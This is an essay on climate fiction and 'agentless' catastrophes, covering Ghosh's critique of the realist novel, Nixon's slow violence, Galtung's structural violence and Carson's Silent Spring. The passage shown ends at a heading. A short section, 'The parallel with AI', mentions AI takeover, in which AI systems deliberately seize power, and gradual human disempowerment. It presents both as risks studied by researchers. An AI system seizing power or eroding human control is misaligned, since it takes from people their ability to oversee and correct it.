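# Climate fiction, slow violence and the depiction of catastrophes that nobody intends

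## What is an agentless catastrophe, and why is it hard to tell as a story?

An agentless catastrophe is a large harm that results from many people's actions but that no one intends or directs. Climate change is the clearest case. Drivers, farmers, power companies and governments emit greenhouse gases for ordinary reasons, and together these gases warm the planet, raise sea levels and harm people who live far away or in later centuries. Novelists and film-makers find such catastrophes hard to depict because the usual materials of a story (a hero, an enemy, a turning point) are hard to find in them. Critics disagree about how serious this difficulty is and whether it lies in the events, the habits of novelists or the audience.

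### Three properties

An agentless catastrophe has many small causes, none of which matters much alone. Its effects come gradually, over years or centuries. No one intends the combined result, even where people fully intend each act that contributes to it.

These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. A bank run has thousands of small causes, and no depositor wants the bank to fail, yet it can be over in a weekend. A poisoner who puts a little arsenic in the tea every evening works slowly, but alone and on purpose. The philosopher Dale Jamieson similarly varies a bicycle theft in cases that appear in the lecture notes *Dale Jamieson, Climate Change (=CC), Responsibility, and Justice*. In the plain version, Jack steals Jill's bicycle. In the next, Jack is one of a group of strangers who each independently take one part, until no bicycle is left. Jill has lost just as much,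 but there is no one she could call the thief of the bicycle.

An assassination has none of the three properties. One person fires, the victim dies within minutes or days, and the death was the purpose. A nuclear strike on a city barely has them either. Thousands of people built and maintained the weapon, and fallout goes on killing for decades, an example of what the literary scholar Rob Nixon calls slow violence, harm so gradual and dispersed that people rarely see it as violence. But a handful of people give the order knowing what will follow, and the city burns in a day. In *The Climate of History*, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty (2009) draws the contrast by intent: a nuclear war would have been "a conscious decision", whereas climate change is an unintended consequence of what people do. That is a little too neat, since a false alarm could also start a nuclear war, but even then somebody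 would give an order at a particular minute. Size is not the obstacle to telling the story, because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and writers still find plots for thrillers about one.

Sea level rise has all three properties. Jamieson (2015), in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, compares one person's emissions to an invisible smidgen that one of many people tosses into a blender. When a man drinks the mixture, it is hard to say who contributed which part of the chalky taste. Emissions are even harder to trace because they do not simply pile up. Jamieson thinks two pictures that philosophers often use for joint harm fit emissions poorly: a thousand torturers who each turn a knob by an imperceptible amount, and a car that leaves the mud only when four people push. The carbon dioxide from a Sunday drive passes in and out of the ocean and living things, very slightly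 alters flows that are themselves changing, and affects the weather only through overall warming, so no one can trace it from the exhaust pipe to a flooded house.

The pace is hard to picture too. Jamieson cites an estimate that if all carbon dioxide emissions stopped once the atmosphere held 450 parts per million, the seas would still be rising in the year 3000. This is partly because the gas stays in the air for so long. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Stephen Gardiner (2006) quotes a calculation that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air after a thousand years, and about 7 per cent after a hundred thousand. The warming people feel now comes mainly from past emissions, so by the time a society recognises serious harm, it has already committed itself to further harm.

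No one wants serious climate change, and Gardiner uses the prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory, to explain how it happens anyway. Every country would rather have all countries restrict their emissions than have none do so. Yet each country does better by not restricting its own, whatever the others do, so by acting sensibly they produce an outcome that all of them like less. The problem is worse between generations. People now living get the cheap energy, their descendants get most of the damage, and each new generation faces the same temptation. The living also cannot negotiate with people who do not exist yet, as countries can with each other.

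The word "agentless" can mislead, because people cause these catastrophes and can be blamed for them, even though nobody intends them. An asteroid on course for the Earth would be a different kind of catastrophe, because nobody's conduct put it there. Jamieson assigns responsibility for climate change to international bodies, states, individuals and firms, each according to what it can do, and thinks that the moral responsibility of firms has had far too little attention. Gardiner holds the richer nations mainly responsible for emissions, and expects many of the people with political and economic power to resist change because they have a stake in the present system. An oil company that lobbies against a carbon tax intends to keep selling oil, and we can blame it for a flood it could foresee without supposing that it wanted the flood.

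### What a conventional plot needs

Most conventional plots in novels and films need a character who wants something, an opponent, a decisive event, a deadline and an ending. The three cases differ greatly in how many of these they have.

| | Assassination | Nuclear strike | Sea-level rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character who wants something | The killer, the target, the bodyguard | Leaders, officers, anyone trying to prevent the launch | Billions of people who want heat, food and travel; no one who wants the result |
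| An opponent | Killer and bodyguard oppose each other | An enemy state, or a reckless commander | None for the process as a whole |
| A decisive event | The shot | The launch | None; each storm or flood is a local part |
| A deadline | The hour of the motorcade | The minutes of a missile's flight | Only the target dates that governments choose |
| An ending | Death or escape | Destruction or a stand-down | None within any character's lifetime |

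The lack of an opponent may be the storyteller's biggest problem. In *If Only Gay Sex Caused Global Warming*, an essay for the *Los Angeles Times*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2006) argued that human brains evolved to attend above all to other people's actions and intentions. He said this is why people worry more about anthrax, which kills roughly no one each year, than about influenza, which kills a quarter to half a million, because somebody sends anthrax on purpose. Gilbert added that people hardly notice slow change, such as a refrigerator's hum rising in pitch over several weeks. Lack of intent and slow pace are two of the three properties of an agentless catastrophe, so if Gilbert is right, what makes the subject hard to plot also makes it easy to ignore. However, the essay reports no experiment on climate change, so it makes the difficulty plausible but doesn't establish it.

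It is also hard to say where an agentless catastrophe begins and ends. In *Climate Change and Un-Narratability*, the literary scholar Hannes Bergthaller borrows Tzvetan Todorov's minimal definition of plot as a shift from one equilibrium to another, with a period of imbalance in between. He applies it to a graph of the Earth's temperature over five hundred million years. The roughly 12,000 mild years since the last ice age look like an equilibrium that humans have now disturbed. On a longer stretch of the graph, they are a brief warm interval between ice ages, and on a still longer stretch the ice ages are themselves the disturbance. The data don't settle where the story starts or which state is normal, so the choice reflects the interests of whoever tells it. This is partly true of an assassination too, since a biographer may open with the shot or with a grievance from twenty years earlier.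 But for most readers that story ends with the funeral, and the story of a rising sea has no comparable ending.

A writer can restore most of the missing elements by telling of one family in one flood, with a pressing aim, a night to survive and a morning after. But that story is about the flood, and the rise of the sea, which no one intended, becomes only a setting or a line of explanation. The Producers Guild's *Beyond the Three-Act Structure*, a guide for film and television producers, points to a related mismatch. Heroes of conventional films tend to solve an outer problem by overcoming an inner one, but a displaced farmer cannot stop the water by growing as a person.

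### Climate fiction

Climate fiction includes novels, stories, films and series that deal with human-caused climate change. The short form "cli-fi" dates from 2007 or 2008 and is usually credited to the journalist and activist Dan Bloom. In *Climate Fiction in English*, Caren Irr (2017) writes that the term's exact origins are obscure but that Bloom played a crucial part in its history. By 2013 the term was prominent in newspapers.

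Stories of a changed climate are much older than the term "climate fiction." In Jules Verne's *The Purchase of the North Pole* (1889), a gun club plans to tilt the Earth's axis with a cannon shot, so the story has planners and a date. In J. G. Ballard's *The Drowned World* (1962), the sun causes the flooding of London, which makes the novel an ancestor of climate fiction rather than an example of it. In his *The Burning World* (1964), industrial pollution causes a drought. Susan Gaines's *Carbon Dreams* (2000) was an early literary novel about human-caused warming, and Margaret Atwood, Barbara Kingsolver, Kim Stanley Robinson and many others have since written about it. Irr also names Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*, among the genre's sources. Carson imagines a place where the birds have gone, and writes that no enemy was to blame because "the people had done it themselves."

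Irr finds that these novels tend to move quickly from crisis to crisis and to turn on a flood or a collapse of the food system. Novelists thus often supply the decisive event that the process itself lacks. In Irr's account, though, the real turning point usually comes before the book opens, in a recent past when no one noticed it, and the characters can seldom do more than adapt. Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), about an official body that speaks for future generations, is a major exception that came out after Irr wrote.

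Discussions of the genre often use two other terms. The realist novel depicts probable events in everyday life and has dominated literary fiction since the nineteenth century. The novelist Amitav Ghosh argues that its focus on the probable has left it poorly equipped for climate change. The Anthropocene is the name that the chemist Paul Crutzen and the marine scientist Eugene Stoermer proposed in 2000 for the period in which human activity has become a geological force.

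### The parallel with AI

Some researchers on artificial intelligence describe a possible catastrophe with the same three properties. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe humans losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people step by step, with no coordinated seizure of power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents behind it and no single defining event. In an AI takeover, by contrast, AI systems deliberately seize power. That story has an opponent, a plan and a decisive moment, as a nuclear strike does, and most accounts of AI risk have told it. Anyone who wants to depict the gradual version faces a problem that climate writers have worked on for decades. The comparison is limited because gradual disempowerment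 is a forecast, while sea-level rise is already being measured. Jedlička (2026) also objects, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that the gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when we should expect conflict and resistance, which, if true, would give the real process more plot than these scenarios contain.

### Three separate questions

Bergthaller describes a belief, popular with champions of literature, that society has failed to respond to climate change because no one has told the right stories about it. This belief combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether an agentless catastrophe can be depicted at all, which one successful book would settle. The second is whether any existing book or film has done so, and the answer depends on what counts as a depiction. In her review of Ghosh, *The Readers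 of the Future Have Become Shitty Literary Critics*, Kate Marshall objects to critics who look only for works that are openly about climate change and so miss novels that respond to it indirectly.

Even a perfect depiction of an agentless catastrophe might not change what its audience does. The countries in Gardiner's dilemma already understand their situation, but they have no way to hold one another to an agreement. If a novel made every reader see the whole process, each country would still gain by leaving the emissions cuts to the others, unless the novel also changed what its readers wanted, which the model treats as fixed.

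## Is the realist novel unable to hold climate change?

Amitav Ghosh makes his case against the realist novel in *The Great Derangement* (2016), a book of three essays on fiction, history and politics. He criticizes only the kind of novel that literary journals take seriously, and he considers fiction better suited than any other cultural form to imagining other ways of living.

### The Delhi tornado

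Ghosh's argument starts with a tornado he lived through in Delhi on 17 March 1978, when he was a 21-year-old student. He tells the story in *Writing the Unimaginable*, an essay in The American Scholar adapted from the book. He had left a library early that afternoon because of a hailstorm, made a short detour to see a friend, and was walking back by a road he rarely used when a grey funnel came down out of a cloud and headed towards him. He crouched on a small balcony while bicycles, lampposts and whole tea stalls flew past. The next day's newspaper reported 30 dead and 700 hurt and called the storm a cyclone. The paper didn't call it a tornado until the day after, because meteorologists had no record of an earlier one anywhere in the region.

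Storms and floods recur in Ghosh's novels, but he tried and failed to put a tornado into one. He thought that if he read in somebody else's book about a character who turns down an unfamiliar road just as the first tornado in the city's history arrives, he would assume the author had run out of ideas.

Ghosh explains this historically. He calls probability theory and the modern novel "twins" because they appeared at about the same time and among the same people. Earlier storytellers delighted in the unlikely, and *The Arabian Nights* and *The Decameron* go straight from one extraordinary event to the next. Novelists also need extraordinary events to have a story to tell, but they learned to hide them. Ghosh takes this point from the literary theorist Franco Moretti, who calls the everyday details that hide these events "fillers". The fillers move into the foreground and the extraordinary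 event moves into the background, where it still drives the plot. Moretti thinks that middle-class readers enjoyed fillers because their own lives had become so regular. In *Madame Bovary*, Flaubert makes fun of the romances Emma reads as a girl, with their fainting ladies and horses ridden to death, and then marries her into a world where nothing of the kind happens.

Geologists went through something similar. In the nineteenth century the followers of Charles Lyell, who held that slow and uniform processes had shaped the Earth, defeated the catastrophists partly by making them look unmodern. They won so completely that geologists derided Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for decades. In 1985, after some scientists had proposed that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, a *New York Times* editorial was still advising astronomers to leave the search for causes in the stars to astrologers.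 The evidence eventually forced geologists to accept rare violent events alongside regular laws, but Ghosh says that nothing has ever forced novelists to do the same.

Events therefore have to meet a stricter standard of probability in a novel than in life. Running into a long-lost childhood friend is only slightly unlikely in life, yet a novelist has to work hard to make it convincing. A freak tornado is unlikely even in life, so it is harder still to make convincing. Ghosh compares serious fiction to a manor house, and says that a writer who uses such an event risks eviction to the outbuildings, where fantasy, horror and science fiction are kept. Surrealists and magical realists welcome the improbable, but Ghosh doesn't want to treat a real storm as magic, because the storm is urgent only if readers take it as real.

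### Improbability and slowness

Ghosh expects the present era of global warming to bring more and more weather that looks wildly unlikely. His main example is Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York and New Jersey in 2012. Sandy veered sharply west in the middle of the Atlantic, as no recorded hurricane had done, and merged with a winter storm. Statistical forecasting models failed, although models based on the laws of physics predicted its path well. Officials base emergency decisions largely on probabilities, so they underestimated the danger and acted late. Ghosh calls this improbability the first of many ways global warming defies literary fiction.

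This is a different problem from the slow pace of an agentless catastrophe. The Delhi tornado travelled about five kilometres in two or three minutes, and as far as Ghosh knows, climate change had nothing to do with it. A novelist who expects nature to change gradually and regularly should, if anything, find sea-level rise easier to accept than a tornado, because it is gradual and fairly regular. So even if Ghosh is right about probability, he has explained only why novelists avoid the sudden flood, not why they leave out the decades of warming that made it more likely.

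Ghosh does know about slow change. He set *The Hungry Tide* (2004) in the Sundarbans, the mangrove forest of the Bengal delta, where a stretch of riverbank can vanish overnight and a new mudbank can widen the shore within weeks. Most of these changes are cyclical, but while writing the novel he also noticed retreating shorelines and salt water creeping over farmland. A novelist can get around the problem of slowness, as he did, by choosing one of the few places where the land changes fast enough for a character to watch.

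In *On the Obsolescence of the Bourgeois Novel in the Anthropocene*, the cultural theorist McKenzie Wark (2017) objects that climate change is rather predictable overall, though its local effects may be uncertain. Wark also thinks that it moves in a third kind of time, neither gradual nor catastrophic, and has noticed that audiences who hear it described soon fall back on the idea of an apocalypse.

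Extreme weather may also stop seeming improbable. Bolze (2026), in *Charged Readings and Momentous Expectations*, points out that supposedly once-in-a-lifetime weather now recurs more and more often. People whose town has flooded three times in ten years are unlikely to find a flood in a novel far-fetched. Ghosh could answer that our sense of what is likely changes more slowly than the weather. He once asked his mother to leave the family home in Calcutta because the sea might submerge parts of the city in the coming decades, and she looked at him as though he had lost his mind.

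Much of what makes the tornado scene hard to believe is the coincidence that the character is on that road at that minute. Novelists have long dealt with this problem by preparing the reader. In *The Work of Fiction in an Age of Anthropogenic Climate Change*, a review of Ghosh's book, the critic Jesse Oak Taylor mentions George Eliot's nineteenth-century novel *The Mill on the Floss*, which ends with a flood that Eliot forecasts throughout. He adds that Ghosh's own novel *The Hungry Tide* ends in much the same way. Both Eliot and Ghosh have therefore put a cataclysm into a largely realist novel.

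### Scale, nonhuman forces and crowds

Ghosh makes further charges that have more to do with agentless catastrophes, including one about scale. A realist novel usually follows a few people, a family or at most a nation, for no longer than a lifetime. The novelist isolates a setting and a period to create a small, stable world that a reader can get to know. But climate change connects distant places and periods, since fuel burned in one country alters the weather in another a century later.

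Another charge is that novelists have lost interest in anything that isn't human. In the old epics, nonhuman beings keep the story moving and often bring about its resolution. Ghosh finds it ironic that writers narrowed their attention to people just as people were changing the atmosphere. Chakrabarty thinks historians must revise their basic assumptions, and Ghosh, following him, asks the same of novelists. He prefers to call today's weather "uncanny". A storm isn't human, yet everyone who has burned fuel has contributed a little to the storms of a warmer world, and a lyrical nature writer has no ready way to describe this.

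The last charge is that the realist novel leaves out crowds. In 1988 John Updike reviewed *Cities of Salt*, Abdelrahman Munif's novel about the coming of the oil industry to an Arab kingdom. *Protagonist Earth*, in The New Atlantis, quotes his complaint that no central figure becomes real enough to win the reader's sympathy. He missed the "individual moral adventure" that he expected of a novel, and found Munif too interested in "men in the aggregate". Ghosh thinks this definition of the novel shuts out what climate change requires, because people in the aggregate cause climate change. He replies that Tolstoy, Dickens, Steinbeck and Chinua Achebe all wrote very well about people in the aggregate. This is a good reply to Updike, but it is awkward for Ghosh because most of those writers are realists. If Tolstoy could write this way in a realist novel, the obstacle is a later change in taste.

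Ghosh writes that the collective "is banished" from the novel, and Wark has a theory of who banished it. Wark argues that during the Cold War American anti-communists suppressed the proletarian novel, which was about workers as a group, while the CIA promoted a modernism with no such loyalties. Novels of this kind had dealt with fossil fuels directly, among them Émile Zola's *Germinal*, about coal miners, and Upton Sinclair's *Oil!*. The theory can't account for Flaubert, who was writing almost a century before the Cold War, so it covers only the later part of Ghosh's story. But if political pressure did narrow the novel, other writers and publishers can widen it again.

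### Why not leave it to science fiction?

In *Climate Stories*, the literary scholar Ursula Heise accepts most of what Ghosh says about the mainstream novel but asks why it should matter, since science fiction has none of the limits he describes. Its writers imagine aliens, robots and sentient animals, routinely depict the destruction of civilisations, and cover enormous periods (two billion years, in Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*). They also took up climate change early. George Turner's *The Sea and Summer* (1987) shows what happens to class divisions in Melbourne as the sea rises. Nathaniel Rich's *Odds Against Tomorrow* (2013) was still in proof when Hurricane Sandy struck, and its account of a drowned New York needed only minor edits. Heise sees no reason to worry if more respectable novels fail to depict climate change, as long as books like these do.

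Ghosh's discussion of science fiction is one of the weakest passages in his book. He borrows Margaret Atwood's idea that science fiction draws on imagined worlds apart from our own, and objects that climate change is happening in this world, now. Heise calls this an oddly literalist misunderstanding, because science fiction writers have always used imagined futures to talk about the present. Vandana Singh, a physicist who writes science fiction, reviewed the book for Strange Horizons and called the reasoning "stupendously literal". She also answers Ghosh's hint that a fantastic treatment of climate change would be unethical, presumably because it would trivialise real suffering. She says that any kind of novel can do that, and that nobody thinks Yevgeny Zamyatin makes light of totalitarianism in *We* by setting it in an invented state. Wark even considers science fiction more realistic than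 literary fiction, because its writers have to make a whole world consistent, while a literary novelist shows a small part of one and lets the reader assume that the rest is much the same.

Ghosh's better reply, as Bolze describes it, is a worry that people who open a science fiction novel expect wonders and may take a flooded city for another one, even if the forecast behind it is sound. Some novelists fear the label. In an interview with John Lanchester, J. G. Ballard asked him to leave out the words "science fiction" because they immediately lose half the readers. Bolze suspects that critics underestimate readers, since people often apply feelings from a far-fetched story to their own lives. None of these critics offers evidence of how readers actually respond, so the question remains open.

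Ghosh thinks the mainstream novel matters because people learned what counts as likely partly from realist novels. On Taylor's reading of him, climate change is hard to take in partly because it breaks the rules people learned from realist fiction. If so, the novel's neglect of climate change does harm well beyond literature. But this is a very large causal claim, and Ghosh supports it with the history of ideas, which can show that two habits of mind arose together but not that one produced the other.

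Singh also weakens Heise's case by admitting that she found no panels on climate change at a science fiction convention near Boston in 2017. She describes the subject as a niche interest even among writers who specialise in apocalypse. Most science fiction writers still write about other things, although none of the limits on Ghosh's list apply to them, so those limits can't fully explain why mainstream novelists do the same.

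### Novels that already exist

Ghosh imagines readers in a drowned future who search the novels of our time for signs of what was coming and find none, but Taylor expects them to find signs everywhere. Dickens was obsessed with London's dirty air, and *Moby-Dick* describes an extractive industry in detail. Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses* (1988) and Martin Amis's *London Fields* (1989) both use strange weather to mark their historical moment. Taylor concludes that the fault may lie with readers, who have learned to follow the characters and treat everything else as scenery. Kate Marshall similarly complains about critics who notice only the novels that are openly about climate. Taylor also points out that Ghosh deplores the snobbery that keeps other genres out of serious fiction, yet his own tests would admit only realist novels set in the present.

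A later essay on Ghosh in The New York Review of Books adds the storms in *Villette* and the coal mines of *Sons and Lovers* to what he passed over. Its critic still thinks Ghosh's main intuition was sound, and that the longer one looks at novels, the more obliviousness one finds in them. I find it hard to settle this by collecting examples.

Ghosh could also answer that Dickens had no way to connect the fog in *Bleak House* with a warming planet. Readers in 1853 couldn't have learned of the connection from the book, though a reader in 2100 may see it.

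Adam Trexler's *Anthropocene Fictions* (2015) is harder for Ghosh to account for, because it surveys novels that deliberately address climate change and was published a year before his own book. Trexler holds that the subject has changed the form of the novel. According to Bolze, two scholars doubt this. Adeline Johns-Putra finds that most of the novels in the survey build their worlds and characters in highly conventional ways, and Timothy Clark thinks Trexler is describing a new way of reading rather than a new form of novel. If Johns-Putra is right, conventional methods did not stop these novelists from writing about climate change. Those methods may still have stopped them from showing what is peculiar about it, and pointing out that such novels exist doesn't refute that part of Ghosh's charge.

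In a 2016 essay for the *Guardian*, which The New Atlantis excerpted under the title *Amitav Ghosh asks, "Where Is the Fiction About Climate Change?"*, Ghosh himself listed seven literary novelists who had conveyed the changes under way, including Atwood, Barbara Kingsolver and Ian McEwan. He wrote that even if the list grew to a hundred, the literary mainstream would remain as unaware of the crisis as everybody else. This defends his claim by changing it, because a hundred good climate novels would refute the idea that novelists cannot write them and leave only the complaint that most novelists don't.

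The length of the list depends on who draws it up. Some critics greeted McEwan's *Solar* (2010) as the first proper climate novel, but Bolze shows that they could do so only by ignoring science fiction, books for young adults and novels that approached the subject less directly. Earlier examples include Maggie Gee's *The Ice People* (1998) and Saci Lloyd's *The Carbon Diaries 2015* (2008). The list has also grown a great deal since Ghosh wrote. Lydia Millet's *A Children's Bible* (2020), in which children try to survive a hurricane while their parents carry on in denial, was a finalist for the National Book Award, so a novel about a cataclysmic storm can evidently now be accepted as serious fiction. Electric Literature's *Therapy Is Not a Cure for Climate Disaster* cites Millet's work against Ghosh.

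Academic critics still make this charge. *Beyond Cli-Fi* (Hopkinson, 2025) reviews three recent studies by critics who all think realism fails the subject and look to experimental fiction or poetry instead. One of them, Henry Ivry, allows for what he calls the "weirding" of realism, in which climate change intrudes on a domestic story and makes the familiar world strange. He finds it in Jesmyn Ward, Jonathan Franzen and Kingsolver. In Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* (2012), millions of monarch butterflies settle on a Tennessee mountainside when they should be in Mexico. This is at least as improbable as a tornado in Delhi. Kingsolver puts it at the start of the book, where readers will accept almost any premise, and spends the rest on how a farming family and its neighbours explain it to themselves.

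### *Gun Island*

Three years after *The Great Derangement*, Ghosh published *Gun Island* (2019), a novel that reads like an attempt to meet his own challenge. The narrator, Deen, is a rare-book dealer from Brooklyn. On a visit to Calcutta he is persuaded to see a shrine in the Sundarbans, which a legend connects with a merchant whom the goddess of snakes pursued across the seas. Deen's life then begins to repeat the legend. A king cobra nearly bites him at the shrine, wildfires force a conference in Los Angeles to move, and in Venice, where the canals spill into the streets, he runs into Rafi, a boy he first met near the shrine.

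Ghosh has Deen worry openly about these coincidences instead of hiding them behind fillers. Deen tells himself that the meeting with Rafi was pure chance, and then that "nothing was outside the range of the probable". Ghosh also draws his models from before the realist novel. Deen gives up on Henry James's *The Aspern Papers* because its Venice has nothing in common with the city around him, and he feels closer to the seventeenth century, when the Little Ice Age threw much of the world into disorder.

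The New Republic's reviewer, in *The Disaster Novelist*, understood Ghosh's plan but thought he had revived an old form without adapting it to the present. News of the wildfires arrives just as a climate-change denier is speaking. Two of the main characters, a historian and a marine biologist, seem to exist mainly to deliver Ghosh's research. Rafi's journey from the delta to Italy, which could have shown how rising water affects a person's life, gets a single chapter near the end.

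One unsuccessful novel doesn't prove that the method is wrong, and Ghosh was not excluded from serious fiction for writing it, since literary magazines reviewed it as a literary novel. But better writing would not remove two difficulties. Ghosh had argued that treating extreme weather as magical would rob it of its reality, yet here he surrounds it with visions, prophecies and ghosts. He also solves only the problem of improbability. The snakes, fires and storms come one after another, as they would in an epic, and all happen to one man. The slow accumulation of carbon dioxide and the billions of people responsible for it are no easier to see than in Flaubert's kind of novel.

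### What the counts show

Until recently the evidence for neglect was mostly impressions. Ghosh's evidence was that literary journals and book reviews nearly always raise the subject in connection with non-fiction. *To Delight and Misinstruct* (Schneider-Mayerson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) used a codebook to record how 474 short stories published in *The New Yorker* between 2014 and 2023 treated environmental problems. Climate change existed in 10.1 per cent of them, and pollution, deforestation, species loss or toxic waste appeared in 15.6 per cent. According to Rice University's announcement, *Study finds climate change missing from stories shaping modern culture*, 20.9 per cent mentioned at least one major environmental problem. Most of these stories gave the problem little space, and few held governments, companies or the wealthy responsible for it.

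The team compared the result with an earlier study of 250 of the most popular films from 2013 to 2022. Researchers at Colby College and the consultancy Good Energy had checked whether climate change exists in each film's story and whether a character knows it. Green Queen's *Climate Change Representation in Popular Movies Is Low* reports that 9.6 per cent of the films passed both tests. According to The Independent, *Justice League* (2017) needed only one remark to pass, Aquaman's comment that he wouldn't mind if the oceans rose. Fewer than 4 per cent of the films mentioned climate change in two or more scenes.

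Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues had expected the magazine's stories to include climate change more often than Hollywood films, given its readers and its reporting on the climate. In the years that both studies cover, the shares of stories and films that did so were nearly the same, and the team suggests there is an unspoken "cultural climate consensus" about how often to bring the subject up. But films that included climate change more than doubled over the period, while the figure for short stories stayed flat.

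These results give Ghosh's theory mixed support. If the conventions of realism kept climate change out of fiction, literary stories should lag well behind films, which can use superheroes and tidal waves. They did not lag overall, which suggests a cause that writers and film-makers share. The flat trend fits his theory better. Public concern and coverage in popular films rose while the most prestigious literary magazine in English did not change, as one would expect if literary fiction is somehow ill-suited to the subject. But the cause could also be the taste of a few fiction editors at one magazine, and Heise had already suggested that the failure might be editorial rather than literary. Short stories also have less room than novels for anything beyond their main characters, so the figures may understate how much novelists write about climate change.

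The count covers only what writers and editors did, so it can't establish what they were able to do. If anything, the 48 stories that include climate change are evidence against the strongest reading of Ghosh, that literary fiction has no place for it, though a passing mention falls far short of depicting the whole process. Many things other than a limit of the form could explain a low share. Film directors, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Is the Backdrop to Our Lives*, blame gaps in their scientific knowledge and the fear of alienating viewers on a political subject. Singh cites a Yale report which found that most Americans who care about or are interested in climate change don't generally talk about it. A realist who wanted accurate dialogue for such people would have good reason to leave it out.

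## What is slow violence, and how have writers made it visible?

Ghosh thinks the weather of a warming world is too improbable for the realist novel. Rob Nixon describes almost the opposite problem, that many of the worst environmental harms happen too slowly for newspapers and films. He calls these harms slow violence, which *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) defines as violence that is gradual, delayed, spread out over time and space, and "typically not viewed as violence at all". His examples include climate change, deforestation, acidifying oceans and the radioactive remains of wars.

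Nixon opens the book with a December 1991 memo in which Lawrence Summers, then a senior World Bank official, called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". Summers later described the passage as ironic, but Nixon takes it as a serious proposal. Nixon argues that everyone would have recognised the plan as violent if Summers had suggested invading Africa with weapons of mass destruction. A leaking waste dump can also kill people, but they die years apart and their deaths look like ordinary illness.

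### What Nixon adds to structural violence

Nixon built on an older idea from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who wanted a definition of violence that covered more than one person deliberately hurting another. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) proposed that violence is whatever keeps people below what they could physically and mentally be, given the knowledge and resources of their time. By this definition, someone who died of tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably not a victim of violence, because nobody knew how to prevent it, but someone who dies of it today is, because the medicine exists.

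Galtung then separated personal violence, which somebody commits, from structural violence, which results from social arrangements and has no identifiable attacker. A husband beating his wife is personal violence, while a million husbands keeping a million wives in ignorance is structural violence.

Galtung also noticed, four decades before Nixon, that structural violence is hard to tell stories about. He wrote that personal violence matches "our ideas of what drama is" and fits easily into a sentence with a subject, a verb and an object, whereas structural violence has no subject. He compared structural violence to "tranquil waters" because it tends to stay the same for long periods, so people may find it as natural as the air.

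Nixon shares Galtung's interest in harm without an obvious author, but he finds Galtung's idea of structural violence too static and adds the long delay between a cause and its harm. By the time people fall ill, the factory may have closed or the army gone home. Structural and slow violence often overlap, but not always. A hospital that turns away a dying patient who cannot pay does structural violence within hours. If a general orders an army to spray a lasting poison, the violence is slow even though someone chose it. Slow violence is therefore a broader idea than a catastrophe that nobody intends, because some of it is deliberate.

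In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, Nixon uses a phrase from a newspaper to show how delay can hide violence. A 2003 *New York Times* editorial said that "during our dozen years there" the United States killed and helped kill at least 1.5 million people in Vietnam. The sentence assigns blame openly, in the form that Galtung thought easy to grasp, with the United States as its subject and "killed" as its verb. But Nixon points out that its dates leave out the people who died of the war's effects after those dozen years.

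American forces had sprayed Vietnam with Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin. Dioxin builds up in the fat of ducks and fish, and passes to the people who eat them and to those people's children. In 2002 the environmental scientist Arnold Schecter reported blood dioxin levels in residents of Bien Hoa 135 times as high as in residents of Hanoi, far to the north of the spraying. Nixon writes that hundreds of thousands of people survived the war but later died from the chemical. That figure is hard to check, since doctors can seldom tell what caused a particular tumour. But even if the true number is much smaller, the editorial omits these deaths. Its count would include a farmer shot in 1968 but not one who died in 1990 from eating contaminated fish.

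### Why the poor are the likeliest victims and the least counted

Companies and governments tend to put dangerous plants and waste where land is cheap, rules are weak and the neighbours have little power to object. People who catch or grow their own food also take in whatever is in the water and soil, and they can rarely afford to leave. Nixon describes some of them as displaced without moving, because the land around them loses what made it possible to live there.

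The same people have the most trouble getting the damage counted. Scientists rarely study poor communities for long, and when these communities complain, companies with money at stake may pay for research that casts doubt on the complaint. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, Ukrainians had to prove that they were officially "sufferers" to get compensation. Nixon, drawing on the anthropologist Adriana Petryna, explains that this might be only five dollars a month, but that after the hyperinflation of the 1990s a family could depend on it to eat. The authorities kept changing the rules and even the borders of the polluted zones, so it helped to know the right doctor or official.

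Officials sometimes discount people before the harm begins. Before the nuclear tests in Nevada, the US government declared the land downwind "a virtually uninhabited area". Janet Gordon, who lived there and lost many relatives and friends to cancer, said they had become "virtual uninhabitants".

### Too slow and too improbable

Ghosh's Delhi tornado presents none of the difficulties that Nixon describes. It was news the next day, though Ghosh couldn't put it in a novel. A poisoned well is harder to report because there is no particular day on which it becomes news, but readers of novels wouldn't find it far-fetched. Realist novelists have always been good at daily life, and they can show a family drinking the water, going to work, quarrelling and slowly getting ill.

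Climate change presents both difficulties, because gradual warming makes freak storms more likely. Solving one can make the other worse. Adding a gigantic storm gives a film spectacle, but readers of a realist novel may not believe it.

Nixon says, though, that novels about slow violence suffer from a "drama deficit", which tempts novelists to fall back on sentiment and moralising. He also discusses memoirs, polemics and popular science. Non-fiction largely avoids Ghosh's problem, since readers who would find a tornado implausible in a novel will accept one in a memoir. Many of the writers Nixon admires are what he calls writer-activists, who write in support of communities suffering slow violence and sometimes lead their movements.

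### A town that never existed

In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson explained how pesticides kill animals that nobody meant to spray. In one case, a town sprays its elms against disease and earthworms eat the fallen leaves. The following spring, robins eat the worms and die. Carson called this "death by indirection". No single step is dramatic, and the person who sprays the trees never sees the robins die.

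She therefore began with the result. In the opening chapter, "A Fable for Tomorrow", a pleasant town in the American heartland goes quiet. The hens brood but no chicks hatch, and the apple trees blossom but no bees come. Carson acknowledged that no such town existed, although each of its misfortunes had happened somewhere in America. Spread over many states and years, they were minor local news, but putting them in one town let readers see them as a single disaster.

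The fable also gives Carson a way to describe absence. Much slow harm consists of things that stop happening, such as birdsong, and these are hard to depict. Carson describes the silence, which a reader can imagine hearing. Because the cause is still unknown, the rest of the book can proceed like an investigation. The method's weakness is that a hostile reader can call the town an invention.

### A damaged narrator

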